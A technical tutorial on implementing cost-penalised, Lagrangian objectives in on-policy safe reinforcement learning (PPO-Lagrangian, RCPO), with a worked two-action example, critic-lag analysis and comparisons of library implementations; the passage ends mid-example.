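# Implementing penalised objectives in on-policy safe reinforcement learning

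## The constrained problem and the training loop it enters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state) to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, a cost that indicates unsafe behaviour, such as a robot leaving a permitted zone. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit.

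A common way to train under such a limit is to subtract a weighted cost from whatever the algorithm maximises. This formula can be implemented in several ways, because the algorithm computes a series of estimates from the rewards before updating the policy, and a programmer can subtract the cost at more than one step. The algorithms discussed here are on-policy, meaning they learn from data the current policy has just collected and then discard it.

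### Reward, cost and limit

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) cites Kallenberg (1983), Ross (1985) and Altman (1999). Suppose a policy π produces rewards r_t and costs c_t at steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant steps count for less. The expected return and the expected cost return are

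J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ].

The problem is to maximise J_R(π) over the policies for which J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it this way for any number of costs, each with its own limit, and *CSPO* (2026) still uses this definition. A single cost is enough for the discussion below. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the cost its own discount factor, which matters for implementation. In all these versions the limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur a high cost on a particular run.

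To get rid of the constraint, one folds it into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets the weight on cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximising L over policies amounts to maximising J_R − λJ_C. If reward and cost share a discount factor, this is the expected return of a single signal r − λc, the penalised reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) make this observation in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* and conclude that choosing the weight by hand amounts to reward design, since no simple relation connects a given weight to the cost of the policy that training returns.

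The alternative is to derive λ from the constrained problem. The dual function gives the largest value of L over all policies for each λ. This value is never below the best return achievable within the limit, so minimising it over λ gives the tightest such upper bound. Paternain and colleagues prove that this bound equals the best return within the limit (the "zero duality gap" of their title) if the signals are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. Their proof represents each policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is also achieved by some policy, so a problem that is not convex in the policy becomes a linear program.

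### A choice between fast and slow

A small example shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. An agent chooses once between two actions, and then the episode ends. "Fast" gives reward 1 and cost 1, while "slow" gives reward 0.6 and cost 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.25.

Let p be the probability of fast. Then J_R = p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p, and J_C = p. Reward rises with p, so the agent should push p as far as the limit allows: p = 0.25, for a return of 0.7. The Lagrangian is

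L = 0.6 + 0.4p − λ(p − 0.25) = 0.6 + 0.25λ + (0.4 − λ)p.

The best policy depends on the sign of 0.4 − λ. If λ is below 0.4, L grows with p, so the best policy always chooses fast, and its cost is four times the limit. If λ is above 0.4, the best policy always chooses slow, which is safe but gives up 0.1 of reward unnecessarily. If λ equals 0.4, the term in p vanishes and every policy gives the same L.

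| λ | L, always fast | L, always slow | L, fast with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

At each λ, the dual function is the larger of the values in the two middle columns. Its minimum, at λ = 0.4, is 0.7, which equals the best permitted return, as the theorem requires. The correct multiplier is therefore 0.4, meaning that each extra 0.01 of permitted cost would allow 0.004 more reward. However, the correct policy, in the last column, is never the unique maximiser, so no fixed linear weight singles it out.

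*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers who proved the zero duality gap, argues that the situation in this example is common. In the paper's own example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. Flipping a fair coin between the two permitted moves at every step solves the problem. A weighted reward instead makes the agent either stay in one region or linger in neither, unless both weights equal 1, in which case all policies earn the same weighted reward. In general, an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one often needs randomness. When it does, the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the correct λ must include others besides the one that is wanted. If only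 one policy maximises the Lagrangian there, the correct λ does identify the correct policy.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a small problem with the same structure. The maximiser jumps between 0 and 1 at a threshold value of the multiplier, where the dual function reaches its minimum. The problem has uncertain transition probabilities and a duality gap, and the gap disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

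An adjustable λ can bring the agent's average cost to the limit. Suppose λ changes after each round by η times the cost minus the limit, where η is a small step size, and the agent always plays the current best response. A round of fast raises λ by 0.75η and a round of slow lowers it by 0.25η. Near the threshold, the agent therefore plays about three rounds of slow for each round of fast, and its average cost settles at the limit of 0.25. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that the sequence of actions meets the constraint in the long run and comes close to the best reward, but this guarantee does not extend to the policy from an arbitrary round. In their example, a policy trained by gradient steps also reacted late, switching at about rollout 390,000 after the multiplier had crossed its threshold at about 382,000.

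Implementations often add a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness, to keep the agent exploring, and this bonus also softens the jump. With a bonus of weight 0.01 in the example, the odds of fast against slow become exp((0.4 − λ)/0.01), and a fixed λ of about 0.411 gives p = 0.25. Meeting the limit this way is fragile, because the same agent picks fast half the time at λ = 0.40 and about one time in twenty at λ = 0.43, and the right λ changes whenever the bonus weight does.

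### One iteration of training

Real problems have too many states for this arithmetic, and the agent does not know the rewards in advance. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for problems without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO trained on a cost-penalised objective with a learned multiplier. An iteration goes as follows, illustrated with the example at p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

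The current policy first acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps, and the program records states, actions, rewards and costs. In the example, an ideal batch has equal numbers of fast and slow choices, with an average reward of 0.8 and an average cost of 0.5.

Next, the program estimates which actions did better than usual. It uses critics, which are networks that predict future reward or future cost from a state. OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, collects its data with a policy network, a reward critic and a cost critic. The advantage A_R(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings than the policy's average from state s, and A_C(s, a) is the same difference for cost. Once the reward critic predicts 0.8 and the cost critic predicts 0.5, fast has A_R = 0.2 and A_C = 0.5, and slow has A_R = −0.2 and A_C = −0.5.

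With longer episodes the advantage needs estimating, since the effects of an action arrive over many later steps. The usual method is generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise

δ_t = r_t + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic, s the current state and s′ the next one. It then adds up the present and later surprises with decaying weights:

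Â_t = δ_t + (γω)δ_{t+1} + (γω)²δ_{t+2} + …

The decay parameter ω lies between 0 and 1. (The original paper writes it as λ, which here denotes the multiplier.) At ω = 0 the estimate has low variance but relies on the critic, so errors in the critic bias it. At ω = 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed, so errors in the critic do not bias it, but it includes the noise of the whole episode. Replacing r with c and the reward critic with the cost critic gives the cost advantage.

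The critics learn by regression, minimising the squared difference between their predictions and the returns in the batch. PPO computes a batch's advantages before it starts optimising on that batch, although textbook accounts tend to put the critic regression first. The critics used to compute those advantages have therefore learned only from earlier batches.

Now the policy changes. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why advantages are the right thing to optimise. The difference in return between a new and an old policy equals the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy and divided by 1 − γ. Averaging over the old policy's states instead, which is all the data permits, gives the same answer to first order for small changes. The same holds for cost. PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, so it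 also needs something to keep the new policy near the old one. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The clipped surrogate is the average over the batch of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ),

with ε often 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective goes flat once ρ exceeds 1.2; for a negative advantage, it goes flat once ρ drops under 0.8. The minimum makes the clip one-sided: a change that worsens the objective counts in full. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With ε = 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty on the size of the change it was −0.39.

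The clip only removes an incentive. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it bounds neither the ratio nor the divergence between the two policies, and that it does not guarantee safety. OmniSafe adds a separate stopping rule. Its *Base On-policy Algorithms* explains that each pass over the shuffled batch updates the reward critic, the cost critic and the policy, and that the passes stop when the policy has moved too far from where it began.

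Last comes the multiplier, by a rule that Achiam and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* both give:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

With η = 0.1, the example's λ rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The policy, meanwhile, has moved towards fast, although its cost was already twice the limit, because a λ of 0.1 is well below 0.4. Achiam warns that only the policy at convergence is supposed to satisfy the constraint, with no guarantee for the policies before it. Implementations also differ on when to update λ. OmniSafe's guide puts this step after the policy updates, but its source code performs it first, so the example's policy would already be updated with λ = 0.125.

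### Where the subtraction can go

A program can subtract λc from the reward as soon as the data comes in, then run ordinary PPO with one critic. It can instead use separate critics and advantage estimates for reward and cost, then combine the estimates into a mixed advantage A_R − λA_C. A third option is to keep the two advantages separate and add a cost term to the policy loss. The FSRL library does this, applying PPO's clip only to the reward advantages and leaving the cost term unclipped. Descriptions of a program don't reliably indicate which method it uses. OmniSafe's guide presents the Lagrangian method as an adjustment to the reward, but the library's code for PPO-Lagrangian combines two advantages.

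Under ideal conditions, it does not matter whether the penalty enters through the reward, the advantage or the loss. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the penalised rewards are 0.9 for fast and 0.6 for slow, with a mean of 0.75, so the advantage of fast is 0.15. The mixed advantage is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 0.15. A separate cost term in the loss gives the same first gradient step. Over long episodes, the two advantage estimates are still identical if the single critic equals V_R − λV_C and reward and cost share γ and ω, because generalised advantage estimation only adds and multiplies by constants.

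Those conditions rarely hold in practice. Learned critics are always somewhat wrong, and a single critic trained on r − λc, unlike separate critics, has a target that shifts whenever λ changes. The discount factors can also differ. OmniSafe lets the user set γ and ω separately for cost, which one critic trained on a penalised reward cannot reproduce.

Clipping is nonlinear, so it matters whether the cost is inside the clip. Suppose gradient steps have raised p from 0.5 to above 0.6, where the ratio for fast exceeds 1.2. A clipped mixed advantage now gives zero gradient, but an unclipped cost term still gives a gradient towards slow. The two programs therefore compute the same gradient at the first step but different gradients later in the same batch.

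OmniSafe divides its mixed advantage by 1 + λ, which at λ = 0.4 shrinks it to about 71 per cent of its size without changing which action it favours. The library also has separate normalisation switches for reward and cost advantages. The reward switch standardises, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, while the cost switch only subtracts the mean. Dividing only one of the advantages by its standard deviation changes the weight of cost relative to reward, and therefore the value of λ at which fast and slow tie. At p = 0.5, the reward advantages grow from ±0.2 to ±1 while the cost advantages stay at ±0.5, so the tie moves from λ = 0.4 to λ = 2.

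## Subtracting the cost from the reward

The simplest method to program runs PPO unmodified, with one critic, on the penalised reward r − λc. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) calls this a classic method that is easy to implement. If the programmer keeps λ constant, the method is fixed-penalty training. Learning λ takes only one extra line of code, which updates it between iterations.

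The main decision is when to subtract the cost. On-policy programs store the current batch in a buffer. Writing r − λc into the buffer during collection fixes λ for that batch, while storing r and c separately lets the program subtract later, when it computes the advantages. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the second method in Stable-Baselines3, a general library of reinforcement learning algorithms, by adding a cost field to the buffer and subtracting λc inside the one-step temporal-difference error δ. OmniSafe's on-policy buffer has a penalty coefficient that defaults to 0. Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI released with its Safety Gym benchmark, also has a reward-penalised option.

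The timing of the subtraction matters if λ changes between collection and the policy update. In the running example, λ rose from 0.1 to 0.125 after a batch with equal numbers of fast and slow choices. If the program subtracted the cost during collection, the advantage of fast is still 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. If it subtracts the cost after the change, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.1375, provided the critic's estimates also reflect the new λ.

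### Why a fixed weight gives the same advantages

For a fixed λ, one critic on the penalised reward can do the work of two. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive the first step. The value of the penalised reward from a state s is

V̂(s) = E[ Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t) ] = V_R(s) − λV_C(s),

because an expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Now put V̂ into the one-step surprise and collect the terms with λ:

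δ̂_t = r_t − λc_t + γ[V_R(s′) − λV_C(s′)] − [V_R(s) − λV_C(s)] = δ^R_t − λδ^C_t.

Generalised advantage estimation adds up these surprises with weights (γω)^k. The weights are the same for reward and cost, so

Â_t = Σ (γω)^k (δ^R_{t+k} − λδ^C_{t+k}) = Â^R_t − λÂ^C_t.

The equality holds for every sampled step, not just on average. It requires only that γ and ω are shared and that V̂ = V_R − λV_C, which is guaranteed when the values are exact. Inaccurate reward and cost critics would also give the same combined advantage as an inaccurate single critic if their errors satisfied the same relation.

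If the critics are weighted sums of the same fixed features, fitted by least squares on the same data, their predictions are linear in the targets, so the critic for r − λc equals the reward critic minus λ times the cost critic. This equality is not guaranteed for neural networks, because their fit depends on the initial weights and the path of gradient descent, and a single network has to represent reward and cost with the same hidden units.

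### What fixed weights do in experiments

Richer tasks than the two-action example allow behaviours between the extremes, and the trade-off can be gradual or abrupt. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* varied the penalty for side effects in SafeLife, a grid world where agents build or remove patterns without disturbing the rest. In the pattern-creation task, agents achieved fairly high reward or few side effects, but never both. Every agent also had a negative combined score, worse than that of an agent that does nothing. Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well. The exact penalty hardly mattered there while it was small, but the trade-off was much more abrupt than in pattern creation. A programmer tuning the weight in that low range therefore gets little warning before performance drops.

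Choosing a fixed weight should be easier when the limit is zero. With d = 0 in the example, always choosing slow is the correct policy, and any λ above 0.4 produces it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed-penalty PPO baseline in this setting. The baseline subtracts β[h]₊ from the reward, where h is a signed measure of harm and [h]₊ = max(h, 0). In one task, a simulated mass moves along a line and earns the most reward outside its permitted interval. Across several values of β, the penalised agents showed the usual trade-off between return and safety. When the mass started in a state where it could not avoid leaving the interval, the agent with β = 100 matched the lowest peak harm of any method tested.

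Zhang and colleagues tested penalised PPO and other baselines on Car-Circle, a Safety Gym task in which a safe run is possible from every starting state. None of the baselines avoided violations altogether. The comparison is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned penalty could do, because they trained three runs per method and were proposing a competing method, a filter that corrects actions before the robot executes them. It does show that a penalty can be correct in theory and still leave violations after training, because gradient steps may not reach the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

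Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works directly from the cost limit instead of a hand-picked weight. It estimates how a candidate update will change the cost and picks the best nearby policy that is predicted to meet the limit. Achiam describes it as the first algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning to guarantee near-satisfaction of the constraint at each iteration. His thesis compares it with fixed-penalty optimisation at several penalties. Tessler and colleagues, citing the original CPO paper, warn that finding a constant weight that satisfies the constraint is not trivial and that results vary across tasks.

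### Learning the weight: Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler and colleagues designed Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) to avoid setting the weight by hand while keeping the single critic. The critic learns the value of r − λc, the policy update uses its estimates, and the weight λ rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit.

RCPO can also handle constraints that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic relies on a recursion in which the value of a state equals the immediate signal plus the discounted value of the next state, and a constraint on an episode average or a probability of crashing may not fit that recursion. RCPO therefore trains the critic and policy with a discounted sum of per-step penalties as a guide, but updates λ using the original constraint, measured on complete episodes.

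Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the original constraint. For example, a robot with a limit on average torque can minimise the discounted penalty by applying no torque at all, which also meets the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that RCPO finds the best permitted policy. It also assumes that the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that λ is effectively constant while the critic learns.

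The first RCPO experiment used a grid world in which a rover drives past rocks to reach a goal, and shorter paths carry a higher risk of crashing. The limit on the crash probability was 0.01 in one setting and 0.5 in another. In both, RCPO converged faster and with less variance than direct optimisation of the Lagrangian from whole-episode returns. This result supports using a critic, but the experiment did not compare one critic with two.

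The second experiment trained PPO on six simulated robots for a million steps each, with average torque limited to 25 per cent. The baselines used fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO with the fixed weight that produced the most reward within the limit.

| Robot | Best fixed weight within the limit | Its torque and reward | RCPO's torque and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
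| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | none | – | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

RCPO finished within the limit on three robots and slightly above it on the other three. Its clearest success was on HalfCheetah, where a weight of 0.1 produced a robot that earned no reward, while the learned weight allowed it to run at a torque just over the limit. RCPO did badly on Walker2d, where the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward.

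The grid of fixed weights is coarse, with none between 0.00001 and 0.1, a factor of ten thousand. On HalfCheetah the torque fell from 40.8 to 13.87 per cent across that gap, so a weight inside it might have matched RCPO. The experiment shows that one fixed weight does not transfer between robots, and that learning λ brings the torque near the limit without a separate search for each robot. It does not show whether a learned weight beats a well-tuned fixed one.

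Tessler and colleagues offer a reason why a fixed weight can fail even if it suits the final policy. Returns grow during training, so a penalty that balances a skilled agent's reward can outweigh a beginner's. The beginner then learns to avoid cost by doing nothing and does not move past that behaviour. The motionless HalfCheetah fits this account. Starting λ at zero, as they did on the robots, gives the agent time to learn the task first.

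### The critic lags behind a moving multiplier

The equivalence proof assumed that the critic's predictions match the current λ. When λ changes, the penalised reward changes immediately, but the critic has been trained on rewards penalised with the old λ.

In the running example with both actions equally likely, the critic correctly predicts 0.8 at λ = 0. If λ then jumps to 1, the penalised reward is 0 for fast and 0.6 for slow, so the true value is 0.3 and the correct advantages are −0.3 for fast and +0.3 for slow. The stale critic still predicts 0.8, which gives advantages of −0.8 for fast and −0.2 for slow. Both actions look worse than average, which is impossible for true advantages.

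The order of the actions is still correct, and with equal numbers of fast and slow choices the first gradient step is unaffected, because a shift common to all actions in a state cancels. But two problems remain:

- **Sampling noise.** A minibatch that happens to contain only slow choices now pushes the policy away from slow, the better action.
- **Clipping.** Once the probability of fast falls below 0.4, its ratio is under 0.8 and its term goes flat. The term for slow has a negative advantage and a ratio above 1.2, so the clip leaves it active, and it pulls the policy back towards fast. With correct advantages, both terms would be flat.

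Subtracting the batch mean advantage of −0.5 restores the advantages to −0.3 and +0.3. This works because the example has one state. Suppose half the episodes start in a second, harmless state, where fast and slow earn the same rewards but neither has a cost. The old critic predicts 0.8 in both states. At λ = 1, that prediction is still correct in the harmless state but too high by 0.5 in the risky one, so the batch mean advantage is −0.25.

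| State and action | Correct advantage | With stale critic | After subtracting the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, fast | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.55 |
| Risky, slow | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| Harmless, fast | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.45 |
| Harmless, slow | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.05 |

Subtracting the same mean from every advantage in the batch has spread the risky state's error to the harmless state, where the slow action now has a positive advantage even though it is the worse choice. Full standardisation would also divide by the standard deviation, but that would only rescale the last column.

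In longer episodes the lag can also bias the gradient. Suppose the old critic was exact at its own multiplier λ_old, and the program now uses λ_new. In generalised advantage estimation, a cost that arrives k steps after an action then counts at the new multiplier with weight ω^k and at the old one with weight 1 − ω^k, both multiplied by the usual discount γ^k. At ω = 0.95, the value Tessler and colleagues used on the robots, the weights for a cost 20 steps away are about 36 per cent on the new multiplier and 64 per cent on the old. Batch centring cannot remove this error, because the error depends on which action led to the delayed cost. At ω = 1 the bias disappears and only a shift that depends on the starting state remains, but the estimates are noisier.

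Suppose instead that fast incurs its cost one step after the choice, with no discounting and ω = 0. The stale critic assigns no penalty to the state where the cost will arrive, so the advantages are +0.2 for fast and −0.2 for slow, the reverse of the correct signs. With ω = 0.95, the estimate includes the later cost directly, and the advantages become −0.75 for fast and −0.2 for slow. This ranks the actions correctly, although the sign for slow is still wrong.

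How much this matters depends on how far λ moves before the critic refits. If the critic was exact for the old λ, the error in its predicted value is the change in λ times the expected future cost. In the example, the ordinary update from 0.1 to 0.125 shifts the value by 0.0125, which is tolerable against a correct advantage of 0.1375 for fast. In a long episode with an expected future cost of 50, the same change in λ shifts the value by 1.25.

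RCPO's remedy is to update λ slowly. In the robot experiments, λ's step size was 5 × 10⁻⁷ and torque was measured as a fraction, so each update changed λ by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that pace, the critic could hardly lag behind λ. However, the published settings only partly follow the theory's ordering of learning rates, which requires the critic to learn faster than the policy. The critic's learning rate (0.00015) was half the policy's (0.0003).

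Another remedy is to give the critic λ as an input, so it can learn how values change with the weight. Tessler and colleagues write their critic as a function of λ, but the networks they describe receive only the state. Dividing the penalised reward by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe does with its mixed advantage, helps only when λ is large. When λ rises from 9 to 10, the example's value falls by 0.5 without the division and by about 0.01 with it. When λ rises from 0 to 1, however, the divided value falls from 0.8 to 0.15, a larger drop than without the division. Separate reward and cost critics avoid the problem.

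### Reproducing RCPO in PPO

An ICLR Blogposts article repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with the Stable-Baselines3 code and reported an agent that walked forward within the torque limit after a million steps. Its results for fixed weights differed from the original's. In the original, λ = 0.1 gave a reward of −0.4 and torque of 13.87 per cent, while in the reproduction λ = 1 gave a reward of about 1,500 and torque of 39 per cent. The robot in the reproduction stopped applying torque only at weights of 10 and 100.

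The reproduction used a higher learning rate for λ than for the policy so that λ would grow quickly enough. This is the opposite of the ordering in the convergence proof. The results were still coherent, so the proof's ordering may not be necessary in practice, although one robot is weak evidence.

The blog suggests that the penalty had a weaker effect because of PPO's clipping. That explanation is incomplete at best, since Tessler and colleagues also used PPO on the robots. A difference in how the two programs scale reward or torque would have the same effect, because λ multiplies the torque to make it comparable with the reward.

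The printed code also contains a line worth checking before anyone copies it. Its comment gives the usual rule, which adds η(C − α) to λ, where C is the average cost and α the limit. The code below the comment subtracts a variable called constraint_lambda in place of α. If that variable holds the multiplier, as its name suggests, the rule becomes

λ ← λ + η(C − λ),

and the limit has dropped out. In the running example, with the agent always playing its best response, a round of fast near λ = 0.4 would raise λ by 0.6η and a round of slow would lower it by 0.4η. The agent would choose fast two rounds in five and average a cost of 0.4, whether the limit was 0.25 or anything else. Training curves would look stable throughout. A quick test catches such a mistake: change the limit and see whether the final cost follows.

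Implementations with the same name can differ by more than this. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists RCPO alongside trust region policy optimisation as a second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature information to choose each step. Tessler and colleagues ran RCPO with PPO and advantage actor-critic, which are both first-order methods. OmniSafe's benchmark scores for "RCPO" are therefore for the penalised reward combined with a different learner.

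### When one signal is enough

The penalised reward is convenient because it needs only one value network and works with any learner that accepts a reward, including code the programmer cannot or does not want to modify. If the weight λ is fixed, the critic's target does not shift with it, and the equivalence proof shows that estimating one combined advantage loses nothing in principle.

Subtracting the cost from the reward suits problems where the exchange rate between the two is known in advance. Suppose the cost in the example is a fee, and each unit of it actually takes away 0.3 of reward. Fast is then worth 0.7 and slow 0.6, so the agent should always choose fast. There is no limit to meet, and the jump between extreme policies is correct because the best action depends on the size of the fee. The method would suit an engineer who knows what a unit of energy costs relative to the output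 of a machine. It is less suitable when the engineer has been told to keep collisions below a certain rate, because the weight that would achieve this can't be worked out from the limit alone.

Anyone who uses the method should still record reward and cost separately. At λ = 0.4 in the example, every policy earns the same penalised reward, so a log of that reward alone would show a flat line even though the cost could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

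## Combining separate reward and cost advantages

A program with separate critics for reward and cost applies λ only when it combines the two advantages into the mixed advantage A_R − λA_C, so neither critic's target depends on λ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give this as their reason for using separate critics, since their method can change λ quickly.

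### A new multiplier takes effect at once

After collecting a batch, the program stores a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each step. Combining them takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so the program can use the current λ.

In the running example, with fast and slow equally likely, a jump in λ from 0 to 1 changes the mixed advantage from +0.2 to −0.3 for fast and from −0.2 to +0.3 for slow. Both new values are correct. The stale single critic gave −0.8 for fast and −0.2 for slow.

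Separate critics still lag behind the policy. Suppose the update lowers the probability of fast to 0.4. The true averages are now 0.76 for reward and 0.4 for cost, so at λ = 1 the correct mixed advantages are −0.36 for fast and +0.24 for slow. Critics that have not yet adjusted still give −0.3 and +0.3. This error comes from the change in the policy, and ordinary PPO has it too.

Separate critics remove the delay between a change in λ and the policy's response, along with any smoothing that the delay provided. The immediate response therefore helps only if λ itself behaves well. In one experiment by Stooke and colleagues, a high learning rate for λ kept costs under control but made the relative weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swing between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. The agent earned less reward in the long run than with a steadier multiplier. Stooke and colleagues did not test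 their two critics against a single one, so their results do not show how much the second critic contributes.

The cost critic can share a network with the reward critic, and Stooke and colleagues let both share parameters with the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) combines the two clipped surrogates and the two critic losses in one training objective, with a separate coefficient for each critic loss. These coefficients matter when the networks share layers, because if costs are numerically much larger than rewards, the cost critic's squared errors can dominate the updates to those layers, whatever the value of λ. FSRL adds the losses of all its critics with equal weight, so its users have to correct such a mismatch by rescaling the rewards or costs.

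### The limit acts only through λ

The cost limit d appears in the Lagrangian but not in the mixed advantage, because the term λd does not depend on the policy and so vanishes from the gradient:

∇L = ∇J_R − λ∇(J_C − d) = ∇J_R − λ∇J_C.

In the example, the derivative of L with respect to the probability of fast is 0.4 − λ, which does not depend on the limit of 0.25. Suppose two programs start from p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 with the same batch, but the first has a limit of 0.25 and the second has a limit of 0.75. If both update the policy before λ, they take the same policy step. Then λ rises to 0.125 in the first program and falls to 0.075 in the second, so their next policy steps differ.

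OmniSafe gives its policy objective as J_R − λJ_C. Stooke and colleagues also separate the policy update from the rule for λ. They treat training as a control problem in which the policy update is a system with λ as its input, and the rule for λ is a controller that compares the measured cost with the limit d.

The policy update therefore does not account for whether the agent is currently within the limit. At λ = 0, cost has no effect on the update even if the agent is far over the limit. At λ = 0.6, the update keeps moving the example's agent towards slow even if the cost is already 0.1. The cost advantage does not show whether the limit is met, because it compares an action with the policy's own average. For an agent that always chooses fast, the cost advantage of fast is 0, even though the agent's cost is four times the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback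 via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the same point for language models, where a clipped cost surrogate of zero or less does not mean that a response is safe.

It is safer to leave the limit d out of the cost signal and use it only when updating λ. If every episode lasts the full length of T steps, subtracting d/T from the cost at each step changes nothing, because the total shift is the same for every action and an accurate cost critic absorbs it. If episodes can end early, the subtraction becomes a bonus for staying alive. With d = 25, T = 1,000 and λ = 2, each additional step is worth 0.05 of reward, so an agent that survives 500 steps longer gains 25.

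### Discounting cost differently

Separate estimates also let the programmer choose a discount factor γ_C and a decay parameter ω_C for cost alone. The choice of γ_C matters most when the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, as it often does. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, compare the undiscounted cost of whole 1,000-step episodes with d, but list a single discount factor of 0.99 for their advantage estimates.

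The difference can distort the trade-off between early and late costs. Suppose that fast brings its extra reward of 0.4 immediately but its cost of 1 arrives 100 steps later. With γ_C = 0.99, the cost is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so fast and slow tie at λ ≈ 1.09 instead of 0.4. If all costs arrived 100 steps late, this would be harmless, because λ would settle at a higher value. If some arrive immediately and others late, no single λ weights both correctly. The agent will avoid the immediate costs too strongly or the delayed ones too weakly, even when its average cost equals the limit.

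Setting γ_C closer to 1 reduces the distortion, but the cost critic must then predict costs further into the future, which makes its estimates noisier. The decay parameter ω_C involves a different trade-off. If costs are rare and the cost critic has been trained on few of them, a higher ω_C makes the estimate depend less on that critic. The best ω_C may differ from the best decay parameter for reward.

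### One clip or two

PPO's clipped surrogate was designed for one advantage. With separate reward and cost advantages, an implementation can either combine them and compute one clipped surrogate, or compute a clipped surrogate for each and combine those. OmniSafe and SafePO, both libraries of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, take the first approach. Stooke and colleagues use a separate clipped surrogate for the cost.

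Let ρ̄ be the probability ratio ρ restricted to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The single clip maximises the average of

min(ρÂ, ρ̄Â),  with Â = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

The version with two clips maximises the average of

[ min(ρA_R, ρ̄A_R) − λ max(ρA_C, ρ̄A_C) ] / (1 + λ).

Both formulas include the division by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the update under control when λ is large.

Suppose a sampled action has A_R = 1 and A_C = 2, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.2. The action brings more reward and more cost than average, and at this λ the extra cost outweighs the extra reward. Earlier gradient steps on the same batch have nevertheless raised its ratio to 1.3, perhaps because the network also had to fit other samples.

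With a single clip, the mixed advantage is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The unclipped term is 1.3 × −0.5 = −0.65, and the clipped term is 1.2 × −0.5 = −0.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient with respect to the ratio is −0.5.

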